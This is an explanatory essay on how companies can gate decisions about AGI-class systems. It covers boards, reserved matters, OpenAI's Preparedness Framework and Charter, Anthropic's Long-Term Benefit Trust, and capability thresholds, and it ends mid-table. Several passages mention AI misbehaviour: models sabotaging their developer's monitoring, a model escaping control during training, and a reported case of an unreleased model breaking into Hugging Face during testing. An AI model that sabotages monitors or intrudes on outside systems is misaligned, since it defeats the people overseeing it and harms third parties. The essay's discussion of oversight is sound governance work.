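# Defining and Governing AGI-Class Systems Inside a Company: Approval Gates and Readiness Criteria

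## What an approval gate is and who can hold it

An approval gate is a point at which people must stop work on a system until a named person or body allows them to continue. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and some of the companies trying to build it have said that its arrival calls for a decision above the level of ordinary management. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said publicly that the directors of its nonprofit would determine when it had "attained AGI". The technology site VentureBeat reported that this finding would have put the system outside Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. The finding was not an approval gate, because it would not by itself have stopped any work.

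The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, cites a 1997 definition based on rivalling the human brain in complexity and speed, and a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that laid out five levels of AGI. People disagree about whether any of these is precise enough to base a decision on. A company mainly needs to know which systems its own rules treat as AGI, or as close enough to need special handling. These can be called "AGI-class systems".

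### The four parts of a gate

An approval gate has four parts: a trigger, evidence, a decider and a consequence. The trigger determines which systems the gate covers. The evidence is what someone must show before the gate opens, and if the company lists it in advance, the items on the list are its readiness criteria. The consequence is whatever cannot proceed until the decider approves.

Suppose a company called Larkfield classes a model as AGI if it completes, unaided, at least half of a fixed set of 200 week-long projects taken from ordinary office jobs. The research team must then show that Larkfield's monitoring software caught at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that testers planted, and that an outside laboratory got the same result. Until the board of directors votes to approve the model, it stays in an isolated test environment and no employee may use it for everyday work.

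Larkfield's newest model finishes 94 of the projects, too few for the rule to apply. A month later, an engineer connects the same model to better tools and it finishes 106, so the rule now applies even though nobody has trained anything new. The monitors catch 91 of the planted acts, four fewer than required, and the board votes no. Meanwhile, the research team begins training the model's successor, which the rule permits because it restricts only use.

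The Larkfield rule has another weakness. If managers choose when to run the 200 projects and which tools the model gets, they control much of the decision, even though the board has the vote.

Real gates have the same parts. The clearest published one is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its trigger is a capability threshold rather than AGI. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research). A model reaches High in cybersecurity, for example, if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The evidence is a Capabilities Report, which compiles the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the remaining risk. The chief executive, or someone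 the chief executive designates, decides. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development.

As in the Larkfield case, OpenAI has to settle who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Test scores only indicate that it may have. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff appointed by the company's leadership, weighs all the evidence and makes the finding. The group also recommends what to do next, but it cannot delay the decision, because the leadership may decide without it.

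A written approval gate can be incomplete. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had not yet determined what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, and the text required it to halt further development until it had. The gate therefore had a trigger and a consequence, but no defined evidence that could open it. This gap was hypothetical until 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

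A later proposal has a trigger and some evidence, but it lacks a different part, a settled decider. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, suggested common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with each company proving its safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass one. They would base the limits on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text) and other tests, and for the first limit they would ask mainly whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

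A company may also use several gates in sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's employees) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### Boards, committees and reserved matters

Larkfield gave the decision to its board, while OpenAI's framework gives it to the chief executive. The consequences of this difference depend on how companies divide authority.

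A board of directors is the small group with ultimate authority over a company. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the board either manages the business or directs the people who do, under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum*. In practice, boards nearly always direct. Directors meet occasionally, choose the chief executive, set strategy and question the results. Management, made up of the chief executive and the other officers, runs the company between meetings. The chief executive often also sits on the board, as Altman does at OpenAI. Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, according to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*.

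Boards act by voting. Unless a company's own rules set different thresholds, a majority of the directors must be present, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of eight, five directors are enough for a valid meeting, and three of them can bind the company.

Directors also depend on what managers tell them. Delaware law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and suitably chosen experts. This is sensible, since few directors could check a cybersecurity evaluation themselves, but it means that a board's approval is rarely better than the papers it receives. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) lists common problems, including poor papers, short notice, debate cut short, and managers who bring matters to the board "for sign-off rather than debate".

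A board committee is one or more directors to whom the full board delegates part of its work, usually audit or pay. A Delaware board can, by resolution, give a committee nearly all of its power, but the committee may not change the bylaws or approve actions that the statute requires stockholders to vote on. Safety is a newer subject, and Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss requiring AI start-ups to have a security and safety committee.

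A reserved matter is a decision that a company's rules keep for the board rather than managers. Typical examples are a merger, the sale of the whole company, and closing it down. The law reserves some of these decisions. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 271. Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, a company can sell substantially all of its assets only if the board judges that the terms serve the company and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock then vote for the sale. The board may still abandon the sale after the stockholders approve it.

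Companies add items of their own. Under Britain's governance code, boards should keep a formal schedule of reserved matters. CGI's *Matters reserved for the board*, a guidance note for directors and company secretaries, explains that the board controls the business but delegates its daily running, so everybody needs to know which decisions the board keeps. FRP Advisory's *Matters Specifically Reserved for Decision by the Board* (2025) is a typical example. It begins with overall leadership of the group and approval of its long-term strategy, and asterisks mark the items that usually go to a standing committee.

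A company can put "use of an AGI-class system" on such a list. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something as operational as whether AGI had arrived, but that he saw no legal obstacle. He added that corporate law generally requires directors to oversee sufficiently important issues anyway.

### Approving, blocking and being informed

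People who write about AI companies often say that a board "oversees" safety decisions. OpenAI uses the word to describe the role of the board committee behind its stage reviews. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why he joined that committee, uses it too. The word can describe three quite different arrangements, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the directors do nothing.

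In the first arrangement, an action cannot go ahead until the board votes to approve it, so it stays blocked if the directors do nothing. The sale of a company works like this, and so does the Larkfield rule. If Larkfield's eight directors split four to four, the motion to approve fails and the model stays in its test environment, as it would after a unanimous refusal.

In the second, the board can block. Managers decide, and their decision stands unless the directors overrule it. If the board does nothing, the work goes ahead. It also goes ahead after the four-four split, because the motion to stop it fails. Using this power takes more effort, because the directors have to learn of the decision in time, think it worth a fight with the managers they appointed, and assemble a majority. Acting quickly is also difficult. A Delaware board that wants to act without a meeting needs the written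 consent of every director, and the company's rules may forbid acting that way at all. A board that reverses a release a month later can withdraw the model from customers, but it cannot undo what they did with it in the meantime. If the company has published the model's underlying files, the board cannot withdraw the model either.

In the third arrangement, the board is informed. Directors get a report before or after the event, and the rules give them no particular say. They still have power, since a board that dislikes what it reads can always instruct or replace the chief executive. The difference from the second arrangement is procedural. A board that can block has a known moment to object and a claim to the documents it needs, whereas a board that is only informed must notice the problem, demand the facts and create its own occasion to object.

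Companies mix these arrangements. OpenAI's framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility" into the process, which is the third arrangement, and lets the full board reverse a decision, which is the second. Critics at Not For Private Gain (2026) understand that the committee has since gained an effective right of approval. An approval requirement can also be weaker than it sounds. If Larkfield's directors get the test results the night before the vote, with the launch already announced, they are in practice only being informed, even though the launch formally requires their approval.

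### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

Whom the directors owe their duties to matters as much as what powers they have. In an ordinary company, they owe those duties to the company and its stockholders. Several AI developers use one of two other legal forms.

A nonprofit has no owners to pay profits to, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. For OpenAI, that purpose is that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

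Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the company names in its founding document. This duty is loose. Directors satisfy it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve that decision. Only stockholders who hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue to enforce the duty.

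OpenAI combines the two forms. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can replace them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, which is unusual because such committees ordinarily get their power from the board of the company they oversee. *Not For Private Gain* points out that this committee instead holds its rights over the company's safety decisions by contract.

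### Companies that build and companies that buy

Only a system's builder can stop it from coming into existence. The builder decides whether to start a training run, whether its own staff may use the resulting model, and whether to release it, and it can set a gate at each of those points. The builder also has the best evidence of what the system can do. OpenAI, for example, tests capabilities on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to see what a determined attacker might get out of it, while customers ordinarily receive only the version that does refuse.

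A buyer's gate comes later and covers less. For example, a bank considering whether to let a purchased system approve loans might base its trigger on how much authority it hands over, since it has no say in how capable the system is. Its evidence would be the developer's published reports and a trial on old loan files. The bank's board, a committee or the head of lending could make the decision. If the bank refuses, it goes without the system, while every other customer continues to use it.

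There is still little official guidance on the board's role for buyers. The FRC suggests that directors ask whether they know which emerging technologies their company uses, including "Responsible Artificial Intelligence", and whether their suppliers use any. Asking those questions would give a board the third kind of involvement. It would not make the purchase of an AGI-class system a reserved matter, though a board could add it to its own schedule.

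Some companies act as both developer and buyer. A developer whose engineers write code with its newest model must decide, as a buyer would, how much authority to give the model, and must do so before any outsider has seen it. A buyer that retrains a purchased model on its own data takes on some of the developer's role, because the retrained model may have abilities that the original developer never tested.

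## The view that AGI is a decision for the board

One view is that the arrival of AGI is a single event, comparable to a merger, that only the board may declare or approve. The chief executive could not put an AGI-class system into use without the board's approval, just as they could not sell the company without it. Companies do not ordinarily ask directors to vote on a single AI system, and OpenAI's framework leaves decisions about even the most dangerous systems to the chief executive.

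This view is appealing partly because directors who meet a few times a year cannot rule on every model, but they can give one rare decision their full attention. There are four arguments for making AGI that decision, and each depends on an assumption that may not hold.

### The arguments for reserving the decision

The first argument is that going ahead may be impossible to undo. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic, so developers may not get to learn from a failure and try again. She is planning for a project run by the US government, but her reasoning also applies to a company. A company that waits three months for no good reason can still go ahead afterwards, but one that goes ahead wrongly may be unable to correct the mistake. This makes it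 worth losing some time to have a board that can refuse, even if it decides slowly.

Treating AGI as a single board decision works only if there is one irreversible step and the directors can recognise it beforehand. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", a line VentureBeat quoted when it questioned the board's role. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead have a board rule on each major decision, such as training a new model or widening a system's permissions. She warns that a model could escape human control before its training is complete. If she is right, a board that waited for AGI to arrive might vote too late.

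Another argument for leaving the decision to the board is that managers' pay and reputations usually depend on growth. A chief executive who holds back a product has to explain the lost revenue within months, while the harm that the delay prevented never appears in the accounts. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made a similar point about investors, explaining that the company had capped shareholders' returns so that it would have less reason to chase unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". OpenAI has since removed the cap, and its investors now hold ordinary shares.

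Moving the decision to the board helps only if the directors' incentives differ from the managers'. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but it held 26 per cent of the company after the restructuring of October 2025, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raises the concern that this reward could lead the nonprofit to favour speed and could bias its safety committee's release decisions.

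The board can also claim to be the only body that owes its duty to the whole company or its mission. Most officers run one part of the business, but the chief executive is responsible for all of it, so the argument is stronger where the directors serve a purpose beyond profit. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, told VentureBeat that OpenAI regarded humanity as the beneficiary of its nonprofit board, while its for-profit board served investors.

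A board's decision can depend on whose interests it serves. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is worth $100 billion. Using its new model now would carry a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. Waiting three months would remove the risk but cost $2 billion. Stockholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss from going ahead is $0.5 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting. A board that served only stockholders would therefore go ahead, as a growth-minded manager would. If the directors also count the damage to outsiders, the expected loss rises to $5.5 billion and they should wait.

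So the argument needs a mission that the directors take seriously and that does not change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. The directors must also keep their Foundation and company roles separate. Under the 2025 structure, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, was also to sit on the company's board, though a second director was due to leave that board within a year. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors' main loyalty is to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means little.

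The last argument is that a board vote makes it easier to hold people accountable, because it has a date, a list of names and a set of papers. When a decision emerges from months of meetings between research, product and legal teams, investigators may never establish who made it.

That record can matter in court. Delaware directors can be liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they consciously ignore its warnings. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies this duty to AI systems that improve themselves. It argues that the case against directors is strongest when the record shows that someone told them a design choice would make a system impossible to monitor, and they went ahead without adequate controls. No court has yet held that the safety of such systems is a "mission-critical" risk, the kind a board must receive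 reports about.

A record helps hold people accountable only if an outsider can obtain it and act on it. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can intervene if the nonprofit's directors neglect their mission. At a company not controlled by a nonprofit, that task falls mainly to stockholders, who may have profited from the decision.

### OpenAI's Charter and the board's power to declare AGI

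OpenAI put much of this view into writing, partly in its 2018 Charter. In it, OpenAI said that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI, and that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in another's interest, like the one a trustee owes a beneficiary. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the Charter places competitive and financial goals below the charitable purpose.

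OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Unlike most approval gates, which stop a company because of what its own system can do, this promise would stop OpenAI because of someone else's system. It also lacks two parts that a gate needs. OpenAI did not specify what evidence would show that a rival was safety-conscious or had a better-than-even chance of success, and it did not say who would decide. The word "board" does not appear in the Charter, which left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

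The board's power to declare AGI came from a web page about OpenAI's corporate structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. The nonprofit was also supposed to govern AGI technologies once they existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that the related clause in Microsoft's licence appears to have lapsed in April 2026.

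In November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors, of whom three were employees (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three were outsiders. Under ordinary majority voting with everybody present, a declaration of AGI needed four votes. The three employees could have blocked one by voting together, so management still had some control over the board's decision.

OpenAI's board still had the power to declare AGI in September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. OpenAI completed its restructuring a month later. Not For Private Gain found that the restructuring left the nonprofit with no right to govern AGI beyond its safety approvals and its power over the company's directors. OpenAI's current description of its structure does not include the board's power to declare AGI.

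The two attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter, which contains the promise to stop and assist, as the principles for pursuing its mission. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, then set out five principles for OpenAI without repeating the promise. But he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes further than Altman's text, which does not withdraw or mention the Charter. Whether the promise has any force probably depends on the directors and ultimately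 on the attorneys general.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, protects its mission differently, by giving a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. The Trust supplements Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

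Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust. Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has a background in law, governance and international affairs. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which says trustees have no financial stake in the company.

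The Trust holds Class T shares, which carry voting power but no claim on profits. They let the trustees elect and remove certain directors, whose number was to grow gradually (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). That number has now reached a majority of the board's seats, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026), which describes the papers Anthropic (2026) filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

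The trustees' power is limited to choosing directors. Class T shares generally carry no vote on other stockholder business, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. The trustees can advise against releasing a dangerous model, but to stop the release they would need the directors to overrule the managers, and replacing reluctant directors might take longer than releasing the model.

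Anthropic's seven co-founders also keep a great deal of control through a single share, which they jointly direct and which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which would become fully effective only after enough founders had left. He thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

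Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee, an effect that is almost the reverse of the Trust's purpose. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

The design answers the argument about incentives, since people with no money at stake choose most of the directors. But it does not treat AGI as an event for the trustees to declare, and their influence depends on noticing a problem and finding directors who will act. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic has warned investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

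### What experts said about boards and internal audit

Directors need a reliable way to learn what is happening inside the company, whoever appoints them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed specialists about this for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023). Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, 25 of them from AI developers and most of the others from universities and civil society. Respondents rated 50 statements about what developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

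| Practice | What it involves | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Identifying and analysing a powerful model's risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Board risk committee | A permanent committee of directors that oversees risk management | 1.4 |
| Chief risk officer | A senior executive responsible for risk management | 1.4 |
| Internal audit | A team, independent of senior management, that checks risk management and reports to the board | 1.3 |
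| Enterprise risk management | A general framework for managing the company's risks | 1.0 |
| All 50 statements | | 1.39 |

Respondents supported the three governance bodies about as much as the average item on the list, but all 50 statements had a positive average, so this support is weaker than it sounds. The researchers suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, and did not ask respondents for their reasons. They also acknowledged that the sample probably leaned towards experts they already knew.

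The survey's wording is the bigger limitation for the question of who should approve AGI. The statement on the board committee concerns oversight, and none of the 50 statements is about whether directors should declare AGI or vote on a system. The survey supports giving the board better information, which a company could do while leaving the decision to managers. In free comments, two respondents did propose that developers adopt merge-and-assist clauses, much like OpenAI's promise.

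Jonas Schuett, the survey's lead author, and his colleagues urged developers to consider a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Judging by public information, no developer seemed to have any of these at the time. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. Internal audit is less familiar outside banking and large listed companies. It is useful because internal auditors report directly to the directors, so the chief executive does not control what they pass on, whereas a chief risk officer is a manager and can come under pressure from other managers.

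One respondent recommended the "three lines of defence", a standard way of dividing up risk management. The teams that build and run a product are the first line and manage its risks day to day. Risk and compliance specialists, the second line, set limits and check that those teams respect them. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both.

At Larkfield, the risk office would set the dates and tools in advance, the research team would run the 200 office projects, and the auditors would tell the board whether anyone had departed from the plan. This would fix the weakness in Larkfield's original rule, but the auditors could not tell the board whether half of the 200 projects was the right threshold.

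### Directors of companies that buy AI

Directors may have legal reasons to consider AGI even if their company buys AI systems rather than building them. The Stanford Law School analysis covers systems that make lasting changes to how they improve themselves, get better at doing so with each round, and do it with little human approval. A routing agent that a logistics company buys could meet all three conditions if it rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. That company might even be a clearer test case in court than a research laboratory.

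Directors in that position should ask management whether the system can change its own code or training procedures without a person reviewing each material change, and whether the company keeps logs that would let it reconstruct those changes. The analysis also recommends an approval gate for sensitive actions, an isolated environment for the system, and logs that nobody can edit. Courts generally leave the choice of controls to the board, as long as some reasonable set of controls exists.

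None of this requires the board to vote on the purchase. But a buyer that wants to reserve its top tier for the board could base a rule on the same conditions. The logistics company might let a depot manager adopt software that suggests routes, require the risk office's approval for software that changes routes by itself, and send anything that rewrites its own code to the board. Such a rule avoids the word AGI, and an employee with no AI expertise could usually apply it.

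### Whether directors know enough

One objection is that part-time directors are poor judges of an advanced AI system. They may spend only a few days a year on the subject, and they would have to rule on test results that even full-time researchers dispute. Their vote could delay the decision without improving it, and create a false sense of security.

Defenders reply that boards routinely decide things they could not work out for themselves, such as whether to approve a merger, by relying on the advice of bankers and lawyers. The Stanford Law School analysis makes the same point about AI, arguing that directors need not understand a system's architecture but must require management to monitor it and report the results.

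If the board gets its answers only from management, however, the decision effectively returns to the people whose incentives were the reason for involving the board. The board therefore needs advisers whom managers do not control, such as internal auditors or an outside laboratory, or directors with expertise of their own. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of technical experts with binding authority. OpenAI has moved some way in that direction by appointing Christiano. The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, and both will presumably depend more on advice.

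Advice also helps with some questions more than others. An outside laboratory can tell Larkfield's directors whether the monitors caught 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. It cannot settle in the same way whether a model "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", because experts may agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the results amount to AGI. The directors would then have to choose between their advisers, which requires the knowledge they needed the advisers for.

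## The view that specific capabilities, not AGI, should trigger the decision

Larkfield's directors would face an easier question if their rule named specific abilities instead of AGI. Experts who disagree about whether a model "outperforms humans" can often agree on whether it can break into a company's network, because testers can build a copy of the network and let the model try. One view is therefore that a company should list the abilities that could cause severe harm, test for each one separately, and stop for a decision when a model reaches a set level in any of them. Several of the largest developers work this way, under published rules called frontier safety policies.

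### The case for leaving AGI out

A model does not need general ability to be dangerous. Suppose Larkfield's next model finishes 60 of the 200 office projects, short of the 100 that would bring it under the AGI rule, but can find unknown flaws in hospital software and exploit them without help. Larkfield's managers could release it without asking the board. A year later, with customers already using that model, a different one finishes 130 projects because it is excellent at contracts, spreadsheets and scheduling. The board has to vote on the second model, though it is no more useful to a hacker than a search engine.

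OpenAI (2023) gave a similar reason when it published the first version of its framework, explaining that an increase in any one category of risk would trigger its procedures because abilities in different fields do not necessarily improve at the same rate. Astra's Critical designation in September 2026 fits this pattern, since it rested on the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

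Naming a specific ability also helps a company choose safeguards. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and check who its customers are. Those measures do little against a model that sabotages its developer's monitoring software from inside. That danger calls for restricted permissions and logs the model cannot edit. A finding that the model is AGI would not help the developer choose between these measures. OpenAI said in 2023 that separate categories let it assign specialists to each danger and reduce the need for broader, more disruptive action.

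Lawmakers have also moved toward rules based on specific capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes two such provisions, neither of which mentions AGI. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

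METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. Nine of the twelve included capability thresholds. Even Magic, a developer of coding models that calls its document an *AGI Readiness Policy*, lists separate dangers such as cyberattack and the automation of AI research. The companies borrowed from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent choices would be. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its two main reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy helped shape its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

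### How OpenAI chooses and tests for abilities

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework (Version 2), OpenAI tracks a capability only if five conditions hold. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

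These conditions keep the list to three tracked categories. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 but dropped it in version 2 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

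| Ability | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
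| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal use |
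| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research and development | Security controls |

OpenAI first runs automated tests on each model and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. If the advisory group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to misuse the model, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside evaluator. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

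The process also applies when OpenAI significantly changes how people can use an existing model, for instance by letting customers retrain it. That would cover at least some cases like Larkfield's, in which an engineer pushed an old model over the threshold by connecting it to better tools.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and EU law, notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out. This approach is cautious, but it means that a threshold can apply to a model that lacks the ability in question.

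### From a test result to a decision

After OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides that a model is over a threshold, it reviews the safeguards. For each one, OpenAI is supposed to choose how to measure its effectiveness and the minimum level it must reach. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

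*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism fits the published text, because OpenAI sets its minimum levels case by case and describes its sample safeguards as illustrative. By contrast, anyone could check whether Larkfield's monitors had caught 95 of 100 planted acts.

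The chief executive or a designate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk at both the High and Critical levels. The leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after the advisory group makes a recommendation. An executive who wants to release a model can therefore approve a change to the rule that blocks it, unless the board steps in.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

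In both versions of the framework, the executives decide and the board can reverse them, but the versions differ in how much information they promise the board. In 2023, OpenAI said the directors would receive a monthly report from the team running the tests, a copy of each case that went to the executives, and suitable documents "without needing to proactively ask". It also said it would consult them when choosing the advisory group's members. Version 2 contains none of these promises, though the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. OpenAI may still send regular reports, but under the written framework the directors now have to do more to learn about decisions they might want to reverse.

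Version 2 may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Most of the framework dates from December 2023. The decision was prompted by signs that Astra was nearing the Critical threshold and by a breach in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

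OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 by early December 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward), whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. It also mentions a new framework that would codify such practices. In November, OpenAI wrote that decisions to move a model between stages "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether either body must be involved. Version 2 therefore remains the fullest published account of who decides.

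### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and five others

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use the same basic design. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the one METR compared, paired each "Capability Threshold" with "Required Safeguards" meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For weapons of mass destruction, for example, a model reached one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use such a weapon, and a higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this text with version 3.0, which relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports and, as Semafor reported, drops the pledge to pause development if safeguards are inadequate.

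Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the smallest set of abilities the model would need for each. Version 3.0 of its framework groups the levels into misuse by people, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. The misalignment group is unusual because it concerns what a model might do on its own initiative rather than what it might help someone do.

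The other developers' policies differ in how firm they are. Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical levels but describes its thresholds as qualitative, because it wants flexibility while the science is young. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so an ability might count less if other tools already provided it. xAI publishes numerical thresholds but says only that it "may utilize" them.

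The table below shows each company's nearest equivalent to an AGI trigger and whether its policy includes conditions for halting release or development. It reflects the policy versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Company and policy | Trigger nearest to AGI | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
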